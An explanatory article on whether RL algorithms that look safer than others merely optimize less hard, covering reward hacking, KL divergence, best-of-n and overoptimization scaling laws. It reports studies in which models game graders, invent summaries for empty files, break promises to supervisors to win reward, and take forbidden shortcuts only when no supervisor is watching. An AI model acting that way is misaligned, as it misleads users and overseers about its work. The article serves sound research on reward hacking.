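# Do safety comparisons between training algorithms just measure how hard each one optimizes?

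## What would make one training algorithm safer than another?

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model by letting it act, scoring what it did and making high-scoring behavior more likely. Developers of large language models use it, along with other fine-tuning methods, after a much longer stage in which the model learns to predict text. The scores only approximate what the developers want, so a model sometimes learns to score well through behavior that nobody wanted. Researchers have compared training algorithms on how often this happens, and some conclude that one algorithm is safer than another.

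In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) call GRPO "the safest choice" when the reward may be unreliable, and advise developers to avoid RLOO when the reward is exploitable. They trained models that take both images and text, using three RL algorithms: GRPO, RLOO and DAPO. As a stress test, they used a deliberately terrible reward that gave +5 for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for anything else. A judge model classed 48 to 53% of the outputs as exploiting the reward under GRPO, depending on model size, and 67 to 68% under RLOO. In the same experiment, at the smallest model size, RLOO reached high reward fastest and GRPO slowest.

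That last detail can be read in two ways. GRPO may exploit a bad reward less than RLOO does at any given stage of progress, or exploitation may rise with progress in the same way for both algorithms, and GRPO had made less progress when training ended. A developer would have a reason to switch to GRPO in the first case, but could keep RLOO and stop training earlier in the second. Yao and colleagues suggest that GRPO dilutes extreme rewards and so slows both learning and exploitation, which is roughly what one would expect in either case.

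### Proxy reward and true reward

The policy is the model being trained, which assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to each possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$. The reference model is the same model before the training stage under study. Training maximizes a proxy reward, which might come from a program that checks answers or from a reward model, a network trained to predict which responses people prefer. The true reward is the outcome the designers want. Nobody can compute it in full, so experiments approximate it with a stronger judge or a "gold" reward model that the policy never trains on.

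Specification gaming, or reward hacking, means raising the proxy reward in ways that do not serve the true reward, or that harm it. For example, in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on the sum of two rewards, one for answering a mathematics problem correctly and one for responding in fewer than 200 tokens (word fragments). Asked for the remainder when $46^{925}$ is divided by 21, the trained model skipped the working and answered 1 instead of the correct 4, using eight tokens.

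Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made the idea precise. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the proxy reward that a policy earns on average, and $J_2(\pi)$ its average true reward. The two rewards are a hackable pair, relative to some set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

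Moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then improves the score but worsens the outcome. Li and colleagues still use this definition in October 2026, averaging over prompts and responses.

The original illustration is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is truly worth 1. Suppose the proxy rewards only a clean attic. Cleaning just the attic then scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms (1 versus 0) but is worth less (1 versus 2), so the proxy is hackable. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable, because no plan with a higher score is ever worth less.

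Unhackable pairs of rewards are rare. Skalse and colleagues prove that if all randomized policies are allowed, a pair can be unhackable only when one of the two rewards is constant. Language models are very flexible randomized policies, so it seems safe to assume that almost any proxy worth training on is hackable. The definition of hackability involves only two rewards and a set of policies. It doesn't depend on the training algorithm or the path that training takes through that set. One algorithm can therefore be safer than another only because of the policies it visits. Its path may avoid the bad ones or end before reaching them.

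The second possibility matters because of a pattern Skalse and colleagues describe in earlier experiments. Proxy and true reward rise together at first, then the true reward collapses while the proxy keeps rising. An algorithm that never reaches this later stage, called overoptimization, will look well behaved whatever its other properties.

### How far a policy has moved

Optimization strength is how far training has pushed the policy towards high proxy reward. It has several rival measures, and the most common one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference model. In words, KL divergence takes the outputs that the trained policy produces, asks how much more likely each has become than it was under the reference model, and averages the logarithm of that ratio:

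$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

KL divergence is measured in nats when the formula uses natural logarithms. If the reference model gives each of two possible answers a 50% probability, a policy that gives them 90% and 10% is about 0.37 nats away. Swapping the two distributions in the formula gives 0.51 nats, so the direction has to be stated. Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the first direction heavily penalizes a policy for favoring outputs that the reference model found unlikely. KL divergence is an imperfect measure of optimization strength because two policies can move equally far from the reference model and end up quite different from each other.

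Many training recipes also use KL divergence to discourage the model from drifting away from the reference model. They multiply the divergence by a coefficient $\beta$ and subtract the result from the reward. This penalty is standard when the reward comes from human preferences. It has become less common in training on problems with checkable answers, where Lambert reports that many recipes omit it.

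### The algorithms

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses no reward. The model learns to reproduce a fixed set of responses, typically written by people. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer et al., 2024) describes how the resulting model often becomes the reference model for later RL. The standard SFT loss has no term for distance from the model's starting point, so the data, the learning rate and the number of passes determine how far the model moves from that point.

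Best-of-n sampling changes no weights. The reference model generates n responses to a prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest proxy reward. The size of n limits how far the output distribution can shift from the reference model's, and Lambert points out that one can still measure this shift as a KL divergence.

Expert iteration trains a model on selected outputs. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) introduced it for the board game Hex, with a tree search as the expert and a neural network as the apprentice. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) describes a version for language models in which the model writes many solutions, a filter keeps those with the right final answer or the best reward-model score, and the model trains only on those. The number of rounds and the strictness of the filter limit how far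 training moves the model.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) learns from responses the policy has just written. A second network, the value model, estimates the expected score, and training reinforces whatever scores above that estimate. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) added clipping, which removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set fraction in one update. Clipping restrains how far each update moves from the previous policy, while the KL penalty restrains the total distance from the reference model. In Ahmadian and colleagues' language-model runs, clipping took effect less than 5% of the time, and switching it off made no meaningful difference to learning.

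*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which uses no value model. The policy generates a group of responses to each prompt, 64 in the original runs. Training subtracts the group's average score from each response's score, divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores, and reinforces the responses that scored above average. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping and, in its original form, adds the KL penalty directly to the training loss.

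REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) also draws several fresh responses per prompt and compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others. The version that Ahmadian and colleagues brought to language-model training treats the whole response as one action, subtracts the KL penalty from the reward, and doesn't use clipping. DAPO, the other algorithm in the stress test, is a variant of GRPO with a different clipping rule.

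*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed DPO, which learns from a fixed set of response pairs in which people have marked the response they prefer. The policy generates no responses during training, and there is no separate reward model. The loss makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the reference model. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to that model.

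Several of these algorithms are closer relatives than their names suggest. With the KL penalty on, PPO and RLOO both try to maximize the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, and GRPO comes near to doing the same (its division by the spread gives some prompts more weight than others). Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result: for a given reward $r$ and a given $\beta$, this goal has one solution,

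$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

When training maximizes reward minus a penalty for departing from the original model, the optimal policy weights each response by its original probability times a factor that grows with its reward. This formula doesn't depend on the algorithm, so any two algorithms that fully optimized this objective would reach the same policy and game the reward to the same degree. Real runs stop well before that point, so their results can still differ. Without the penalty, even full optimization doesn't guarantee the same policy, because many policies may earn the maximum reward and the algorithm can influence which one training finds.

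### An invented comparison

Suppose a team trains one copy of a model with algorithm A and another with algorithm B, and saves three checkpoints from each run. At each checkpoint, they record the average proxy reward and the gaming rate, which is the share of outputs that a judge classifies as gaming. All the numbers here are invented.

| Checkpoint | A: proxy reward | A: gaming rate | B: proxy reward | B: gaming rate |
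|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.4 | 5% | 0.6 | 13% |
| Middle | 0.6 | 12% | 0.8 | 29% |
| Final | 0.8 | 30% | 0.9 | 45% |

*Invented numbers, for illustration only.*

A paper that reports only the final checkpoints will show B gaming 15 percentage points more often than A. At equal proxy reward, however, the two game at nearly the same rate: 12% and 13% at a reward of 0.6, and 30% and 29% at 0.8. The final checkpoints differ because B reached a higher proxy reward in the time available. A developer who likes A's final model can get practically the same model from B by using the middle checkpoint.

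This is a matched comparison, meaning one made at checkpoints of equal optimization strength or equal task performance. Even in this simple example, it can't show whether A would also have gamed 45% of the time at a proxy reward of 0.9, because A never reached that level. Matching on KL divergence or true task performance instead of proxy reward could also give a different answer. Still, the final row alone doesn't support the claim that A is safer. That claim would require B to game about 45% of the time at a proxy reward of 0.8.

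### Three hypotheses

When a paper reports a safety gap between two algorithms, at least three explanations deserve a test.

The strength-only explanation is that the algorithms game the reward equally at equal optimization strength and differ only in how far they got. The shared solution above makes this plausible for PPO, GRPO and RLOO, and a toy model from Li and colleagues also supports it. They gave a policy three possible actions, one of which usually solved the main task while another reliably collected an easy side reward, and computed how training would proceed on average. They compared GRPO, a variant of GRPO without the division by the spread, and the exact policy gradient (the plain uphill direction on average reward). All three leaned towards solving the task at first and then switched to the side reward, so the true reward rose and then fell. This shows that different update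 rules can lead to the same behaviour, but the model has no sampling noise and only three actions, so it is weak evidence about large models.

Alternatively, the algorithms may take different routes to the same reward. Suppose two policies train on correctness plus brevity and reach the same total. One has learned to trim its correct solutions, while the other solves the easy problems at length and guesses on the hard ones. Their true rewards differ even though their proxy rewards are equal. The choice of algorithm could plausibly affect which route a policy takes, since expert iteration only imitates successes, whereas GRPO and RLOO also push the policy away from responses that score below average. Yao and colleagues propose a similar mechanism, in which RLOO passes on an extreme reward more efficiently and so speeds up the collapse into a fixed template. However, a faster collapse alone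 would only mean that RLOO optimizes harder. RLOO would differ in route if it gamed the proxy more than other algorithms did at the same level of proxy reward.

The gap could also arise because the algorithms have different objectives. SFT on human demonstrations does not optimize the proxy reward, so we would not expect it to game that reward as RL does. Lambert explains the difference in terms of KL divergence: SFT penalizes the model for giving low probability to anything in its data, while RL penalizes it for producing responses that score poorly under the reward and the reference model combined. A comparison labeled "GRPO against RLOO" also compares different objectives if only one of the runs has a KL penalty.

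These explanations make different predictions. If the algorithms differ only in how strongly they optimize, the safety gap should close when both runs are matched on optimization strength. If they take different routes, the gap should remain after matching, even when both runs share the reward, the prompts and the penalty. If the gap comes from different objectives, it may also remain after matching, but it should shrink once both runs have the same objective. More than one explanation can hold in a single experiment, which is one reason the published evidence is hard to interpret.

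### Less reinforcement learning, or less optimization?

People who think about AI risk more generally also disagree on this question. Leong (2024) asked it on the online forum LessWrong, in *Does reducing the amount of RL for a given capability level make AI safer?* The worry is that RL reinforces any method that works, which may include deceiving the overseers. If so, developers should perhaps reach a given level of capability with as little RL as possible and rely on imitation instead.

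Leong's question specifies "for a given capability level," so answering it in effect requires comparing models of equal capability. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a survey, reports that models with SFT alone generally perform worse than models that go on to RL. Comparing the two without matching them for capability would therefore usually mean comparing a weaker model with a stronger one.

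One reply to the claim that RL is less safe is that "RL" is too broad a category. Some RL setups make the same updates as supervised learning. A second model can also be trained to imitate a policy trained with RL, and it is hard to see why the imitator should be safer. On this view, the danger depends on how much freedom the training leaves. A walking robot rewarded only for reaching a distant mountain might get there by almost any means, including exploiting a flaw in the physics simulator, while one rewarded or penalized for every step has far fewer options. Another reply is that a model trained with less RL may need more raw ability from its earlier training to be equally useful, and that ability brings its own risks.

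A rival argument from the same forum debates is that the important distinction is between online and offline learning. An online learner trains on fresh outputs of its own, so it can find an exploit by chance and then reinforce it. The standard example is a boat in a racing game that learned to circle and collect bonus items instead of finishing the race. An offline learner works from a fixed set of data and has much less opportunity to discover exploits. This distinction doesn't match the usual categories. DPO on a fixed data set is offline, like SFT, while expert iteration is online, like PPO and GRPO, if it keeps sampling from the latest model, even though each of its updates is ordinary supervised learning.

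One objection to this argument is that an offline learner may be robust to a bad reward just because it rarely tries anything new, and developers use RL in large part to get new abilities. *DeepSeekMath* compared two versions of fine-tuning on filtered solutions, although it measured mathematics scores and not safety. One version drew all its solutions from the initial model, and the other drew them from the model as it improved. The two scored about the same early in training, but the online version was clearly ahead later. A safety comparison between online and offline methods that ignores this kind of difference in improvement will credit the offline method for safety that may only be the result of weaker optimization.

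## What counts as optimizing harder, and does it cause more gaming?

Researchers need a measure of optimization to test whether a method is safer only because it optimized less. They can use training steps, compute, KL divergence, the proxy reward gained or, for best-of-n sampling, the size of n. These measures often disagree, so two methods matched on one measure may show a safety gap that disappears when they are matched on another.

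### Steps and compute

A training step is one update of the model's weights. Step count is a reasonable way to order checkpoints within a run by how much optimization they have had, but it is much less useful for comparing runs, because steps differ in size. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 GRPO runs on programming problems whose scoring contained a loophole. The runs used between 128 and 1,024 responses per step and varied in learning rate, which scales each update. The paper defines the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the responses exploit the loophole, and records the final step for runs that never reach that threshold. At a learning rate less than half the default, the onsets recorded for ten runs of a 4-billion-parameter model show no spread, which almost certainly means that none of the ten reached the threshold. Comparing those runs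 with the default ones by step count would suggest that a small learning rate makes GRPO safe, even though their steps were smaller.

Compute, measured in GPU-hours or arithmetic operations, is closer to what a developer pays for. It is a poor guide to how far the policy has moved, because algorithms use it for different things. PPO trains a value model alongside the policy, while GRPO generates extra responses. Compute also depends on model size. In Deng and colleagues' main set of experiments, the 4-billion-parameter runs used almost four times as much compute as the 0.6-billion-parameter runs (an average of 49 GPU-hours versus about 13), even though they trained for somewhat fewer steps (an average of 193 versus 239).

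### Proxy reward gained

The gain in proxy reward is the most direct measure of how hard an algorithm optimizes, because training aims to raise that reward. Its main weakness is that gaming also raises it. In the same programming tasks, a response earns 0.5 points if the code compiles and 3 more if it passes either the real tests or a weaker check that the loophole exposes. A policy that averages 3.5 points may be solving every problem or cheating on all of them.

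Comparing two algorithms at equal proxy reward is still useful because it shows how much of the reward each one earned by gaming. But it doesn't show that they trained equally hard, since a policy that stumbles on the loophole may reach 3.4 quickly, while one that learns to program needs much longer. Proxy reward also barely rises once it nears its ceiling, even if the policy keeps changing. And scores from a learned reward model have arbitrary units, so a gain of 2 under one reward model can't be compared with a gain of 2 under another.

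### KL divergence

KL divergence measures the change in the outputs themselves, so it can compare runs with different algorithms, learning rates and batch sizes, and even a trained model with best-of-n. When it is small, it also puts a hard limit on gaming. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, use a standard result, Pinsker's inequality, to bound how much the average of a bounded reward can rise at a given KL. A gaming rate is an average too, with a 1 for each response that games and a 0 for each that doesn't, so the same inequality gives

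$$\text{rise in gaming rate} \;\le\; \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}.$$

A policy 0.02 nats from the reference model can game at most 10 percentage points more often than that model does. At 2 nats the limit is 100 points, which rules nothing out.

The single KL number that papers report depends on several choices, including the direction in which it is computed. Suppose training raises the frequency of an exploit from one response in a million to one in a hundred and leaves the relative probabilities of all other responses unchanged. In the usual direction, with the trained policy first, the KL divergence is about 0.08 nats. With the reference model first, it is about 0.01 nats, because almost none of the reference model's responses contain the exploit. The usual direction is therefore better for detecting new behavior.

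Nobody can sum over all possible responses, so researchers estimate KL from samples. The simplest estimator is the average log probability ratio over responses sampled from the policy. In the example, a sample of 100 responses has a 37% chance of containing no exploit. The estimate is then about −0.01 nats, although a true KL divergence is never negative. *DeepSeekMath* uses an estimator with a correction term that keeps it from going below zero, but on those 100 responses it would return almost zero and miss the exploit as well. Estimates can cover a whole response or average over its tokens. An average of 0.02 nats per token amounts to 10 nats over a 500-token response.

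The choice of prompts matters because the formula gives a separate KL for each prompt, and the reported figure is an average. A model trained on programming problems may have changed a lot on those and very little on requests for recipes, so including more recipe requests would lower the average.

A large KL need not involve gaming either. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Koller, 2026) studies RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program can check the result. Reasoning models trained this way sometimes drift into odd or seemingly nonsensical wording in the reasoning they write before an answer. Koller proves that this drift can grow without bound under RLVR but not under SFT. Strange wording would raise the KL even if the answer stayed honest, so matching on KL would pair a policy whose wording has drifted with one that has cheated.

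### The size of n

Best-of-n has an obvious dial, and there is a well-known formula for converting it into nats:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The formula can be derived by giving each response a rank $u$ between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the reference model's responses that score below it. The ranks of ordinary samples are spread evenly, with density 1. The rank of the best of n samples has density $n u^{n-1}$, which is concentrated near $u = 1$. Averaging the logarithm of that density over the selected responses gives the formula.

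The derivation assumes that no two responses tie and that no single response has an appreciable probability. The formula is exact when both assumptions hold and is otherwise an upper bound, which is how Aminian and colleagues present it, crediting earlier work by Beirami and colleagues. The bound can be far above the actual KL. Suppose the reward is pass-or-fail, the reference model passes half the time, and the system picks at random among the responses that pass. However large n is, the system can at most double the probability of each passing response, so the KL never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats.

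| n | KL from the formula (nats) | KL with a pass-or-fail reward and a 50% pass rate (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.69 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.69 |

A paper that applies the formula to rewards of this sort will report far more optimization than took place.

Even where the formula holds, KL grows much more slowly than n, with each doubling of n adding at most 0.69 nats. Matching KL also doesn't make best-of-n interchangeable with a trained policy. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that RL and best-of-n use KL differently.

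The value of n is also a poor measure of optimization strength unless the selection rule is fixed. Aminian and colleagues study a softened version of best-of-n that draws the final response at random from the n candidates, favoring high scores to a degree set by a second parameter. When that parameter is zero, the method reproduces the reference model for every n. They find that softening reduces overoptimization, especially with a poor proxy reward. But at the same n, the softened version also optimizes less hard, so we would expect this advantage if only optimization strength mattered.

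### When a tiny KL hides a huge proxy reward

The inequality above limits how often a policy can game at a given KL, but not how much proxy reward each instance earns. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyzes the case where the proxy reward is the true reward plus a heavy-tailed error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $x$ grows.

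To illustrate with the exploit from the earlier example, suppose a reference-model response scores above $t$ with probability $1/t^2$, so one in a million scores above 1,000. A policy that produces such responses 1% of the time, and otherwise copies the reference model, gains about 10 points of average proxy reward or more. Its KL from the reference model is 0.08 nats, less than half the KL of choosing the better of two samples. A policy that instead scores above a million in one response out of 100,000 gains at least as much, with a KL of about 0.00015 nats.

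Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that, for any heavy-tailed reward, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL from the reference model. If the extreme scores come from errors in the reward, the true reward hardly changes, because the policy behaves like the reference model nearly all the time and its rare high-scoring responses are not actually good.

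The trick fails when the tail is light. If the probability of scoring above $t$ is $e^{-t}$, gaining 10 points this way requires a KL divergence of about 10 nats, however rare and extreme the responses are. Kwa and colleagues prove that bounding the KL then also bounds the proxy reward. They also prove that if the error and the true reward are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit.

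Kwa and colleagues checked which case applies to two real reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, by scoring tens of thousands of random or model-written token sequences. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, with one ambiguous result on random text. They also searched for adversarial sequences with very high scores. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would have gained less than 0.03 points of reward, with a KL divergence of 13.35 nats. The failure described by the theorem is therefore possible, but these reward models showed little sign of it. It is also unclear whether training would find the policies that cause it. Rewards with a ceiling, such as pass-or-fail tests, are immune to this particular failure.

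The result means that two algorithms with the same KL can still differ in proxy reward or harm. A careful comparison would report KL, proxy reward, and some estimate of the true reward.

### Does more training bring more gaming?

The strength-only explanation can be true only if gaming increases as a single algorithm optimizes harder. Otherwise, a shorter or gentler run alone couldn't make an algorithm look safer.

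Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested something close to this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), mostly with small neural networks in simulated environments. They varied model size, training time, action precision and observation noise. More capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward, and in some cases the true reward fell abruptly once capability passed a threshold. The more recent studies use language models.

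*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of open-weight models. In each pair, developers had trained the first model with RL for reasoning to produce the second. The paper tested them in eight settings where gaming was possible. In one, a model must summarize several articles, but one file is empty and the grader checks only the format of each answer. A model games this task if it invents a summary for the empty file. In all four pairs the RL-trained model gamed more often, with increases of 32% to 170% relative to the first model's rate. Averaged over the pairs, the rate rose by 301% in the coding settings and by 43% elsewhere, which is consistent with the developers' RL using many coding and mathematics problems.

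This design has only two points per model family, before and after, so it can't show whether gaming grows steadily with the amount of RL. Some of the earlier models also made too little progress on tasks such as data entry to be able to cheat, so part of the increase in gaming reflects greater competence. The smallest increase came from OLMo 3, whose starting model had already been trained to imitate the outputs of two RL-trained models. Its second stage also included DPO, so the difference isn't due to RL alone.

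Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) made a finer comparison in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, using several checkpoints from a single RL run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They measured reward-seeking, the tendency to do whatever the model believes its grader rewards. For each checkpoint, they fine-tuned two copies on synthetic documents. The first copy learned, for instance, that graders reward a certain coding style and users prefer the opposite, while the second learned the reverse. The "grader gap" is how much more often the first copy uses the style than the second. A model that ignores its grader and serves its users has a negative gap.

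Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports that the gap between the model's behavior under documents making opposite claims about what the grader rewards trended upward over the run. In one test, the model can finish a task only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. An earlier checkpoint broke the promise 40% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 24% when they said that it rewards honesty. For a late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%. When the documents instead set two other authorities against each other, such as users and developers, the gap stayed small and fairly flat throughout training. This makes it less likely that the first gap grew simply because later checkpoints absorb documents better.

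Reward-seeking differs from gaming. A model can cheat out of narrow habit without thinking about a grader, and a reward-seeker can behave well when the grader rewards good behavior. The two are still connected. In a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b trained to hack rewards, the average grader gap was 86 points, against 33 in the unmodified model. The o3 result is also from one run of one model, and *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* reports the increase for only some coding and alignment tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3 before and after RLVR and didn't find the effect. That was a course project, but it is a reason not to assume that every RL run produces reward-seekers.

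Unlike these two studies, Deng and colleagues changed the training itself, and found that sampling more responses per prompt can make hacking start earlier. This is probably because a larger group is more likely to include an exploit, which GRPO then reinforces because it scores above the group's average. If 1% of the responses to a prompt are exploits, a group of 16 contains at least one 15% of the time, and a group of 64 does so 47% of the time.

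It is less clear whether this counts as more gaming at equal optimization strength, or even which run is more strongly optimized at onset. Deng and colleagues count onset in steps, and a step with 64 responses per prompt uses four times as many responses as a step with 16. If the larger groups take more than a quarter as many steps to reach onset, the model has generated more responses by then. The larger groups could therefore look safer when onset is measured in responses, even though they look more dangerous when it is measured in steps.

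Other results from the same runs are harder to attribute to optimization strength. The order of the training problems considerably changed when hacking set in, even with the model, algorithm and pool of problems held fixed. Deng and colleagues used a simulator to choose four promising orders, then tested them in real training. Hacking set in 96.6% later on average than under four standard orders. The share of problems solved honestly before onset was also slightly higher (a relative gain of 4.7%), so the delay didn't come from learning less. Models that hacked more before training also didn't necessarily reach the onset sooner.

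Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, used GRPO to train four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, in small grid worlds with separate proxy and true rewards. One world has a shortcut through a forbidden tile, and the proxy penalizes taking it only when a supervisor is present. Before RL, all four models scored near the minimum on both rewards. Afterwards, two of the three runs at 7 billion parameters reached a proxy reward of about 25 and a true reward of about 10, and the 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40 and 25. In a boat race that rewards entering arrow tiles in the right direction, the models learned to step back and forth on a single tile. At the two larger sizes, they earned a proxy reward of about 22 and a true reward near 0, while completing laps would have earned around 50.

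RL clearly produced the gap between the true and proxy rewards here. But in the supervisor world, the larger models' true reward rose along with the proxy, so more optimization made them both better and more prone to gaming. The models found the exploit almost immediately and settled on it, and further training changed little. (Çağatan and Zhao stopped the 14-billion-parameter runs in these two worlds before they had fully converged.) When a prompt encouraged the model to explore, it took longer to settle but ended up with the same exploit. If the comparison had ended early, the prompt would have seemed to make the model safer.

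Together, these studies make it likely that RL increases gaming when the reward allows it, so an algorithm can look safer just because its run optimized less. As optimization increases, gaming may rise abruptly or level off early, and the rise depends on what the model trains on, so the studies don't support a single curve relating optimization strength to gaming.

### Varied training

The mix of tasks may matter even when the amount of training stays the same. *Physics of RL*, a post on an online forum, gives a toy model of why. A policy can approach each task either by reasoning about what the grader will reward or by using a habit specific to the task. Training makes whichever approach earns more reward more common, and the policy gets better at an approach the more it uses it. Both approaches can eventually earn full reward, so the outcome depends on which one gets ahead before the other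 catches up.

With a single task, training often favors a task-specific habit over reward-seeking. With many tasks, practice at working out what the grader rewards on one task can help on all the others, while a trick for sorting lists is of little use in a sales negotiation. Adding tasks therefore makes reward-seeking grow faster relative to the habits. In the toy model, even a very rare tendency to reason about reward comes to dominate if the training is varied enough. A log-log plot of the required variety against the tendency's initial rarity is nearly a straight line.

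The conclusion depends on the assumptions that reward-seeking is the more effective approach at the start, on average, and that it carries over between tasks at least as well as the habits do. The model also assumes that getting better at a task by habit doesn't help the policy when it reasons about reward, which the post calls unrealistic. One commenter pointed out that arithmetic also generalizes well and has nothing to do with reward-seeking. Varied training should favor whatever carries over, including the abilities developers want.

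Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, 2026) addresses the broader question of why RL makes some traits more common. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, describes the responsible training pressures quantitatively, so that researchers can test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative, such as the claim about variety. If the toy model is right about variety, two runs of the same algorithm with equal compute can differ in how they game because one trained on a broader set of tasks. An algorithm that looks safer after training on programming problems alone may lose that advantage on a mixture of programming, customer service and office work, so a comparison has to hold the task mix fixed and, ideally, repeat the test on more than one mix.

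## Do different algorithms trade true reward for proxy reward in the same way?

If algorithms differ only in how hard they optimize, the true reward should rise, peak and fall at the same levels of proxy reward for every algorithm. Testing this requires measuring the true reward of thousands of responses at many stages of training. Human ratings cost too much for that, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the humans with a large reward model.

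### A reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues defined the true reward as the score from the gold reward model, which had 6 billion parameters. They sampled pairs of responses to the same prompt and labeled the one the gold model scored higher as preferred. This gave them 100,000 comparisons. They held back a tenth for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. Each proxy learned to predict the gold model's rankings from a limited sample, much as an ordinary reward model learns to predict people's preferences.

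They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model against each proxy in two ways: PPO with no KL penalty, and best-of-n with n up to 60,000. The gold model scored the results on a scale where the starting model averages 0 and one unit is one standard deviation.

One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Choosing the best of 10 responses with a small proxy gave "A sponge," with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 described a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55. Single prompts are noisy, so the pattern is clear only in averages over many prompts.

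The gold score measures the general quality of a response, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean more dangerous behavior. The setup also leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want, which Gao and colleagues describe as its main limitation.

### Where the two curves peak

For both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to each curve, using the square root of the KL divergence, $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$, as the measure of distance:

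$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $R$ is the gain in gold score, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted separately for each method (this $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL penalty). Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold score improves at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly overoptimization lowers it. This lowering effect grows with $d$ for best-of-n but only with $\log d$ for RL, so it builds up more slowly in RL.

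The peaks follow from setting the derivatives to zero. For best-of-n, the derivative is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so

$$d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R^* = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}.$$

For RL, the derivative is $\alpha - \beta \log d - \beta$, so

$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R^* = \beta d^*.$$

A figure caption in the paper gives $\alpha/2\beta$ as the maximum gold score for best-of-n, but that is the distance at which the score peaks. The best-of-n gain returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the peak KL. The RL gain returns to zero at $e$ times its peak distance, or about 7.4 times its peak KL.

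To see how different the curves can look, suppose that $\beta = 0.2$ for both methods, and that $\alpha = 1$ for best-of-n and $0.6$ for RL.

| KL (nats) | Best-of-n: gain in gold score | RL: gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 6.25 | 1.25 (peak) | 1.04 |
| 25 | 0.00 | 1.39 |
| 54.6 | −3.53 | 1.48 (peak) |

*Invented coefficients, for illustration only.*

At 25 nats, best-of-n has lost all the true reward it gained, while RL's true reward is still rising. Nobody would see this in practice, because best-of-n would need about 200 billion samples per prompt to get that far. RL has no such limit, so a developer can use it to optimize much further past the point where true reward peaks.

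Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The RL formula has a known flaw, an infinite slope at zero distance, but the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse. Larger proxies had smaller values of $\beta$ with both methods. For RL, a single value of $\alpha$ worked for every proxy size.

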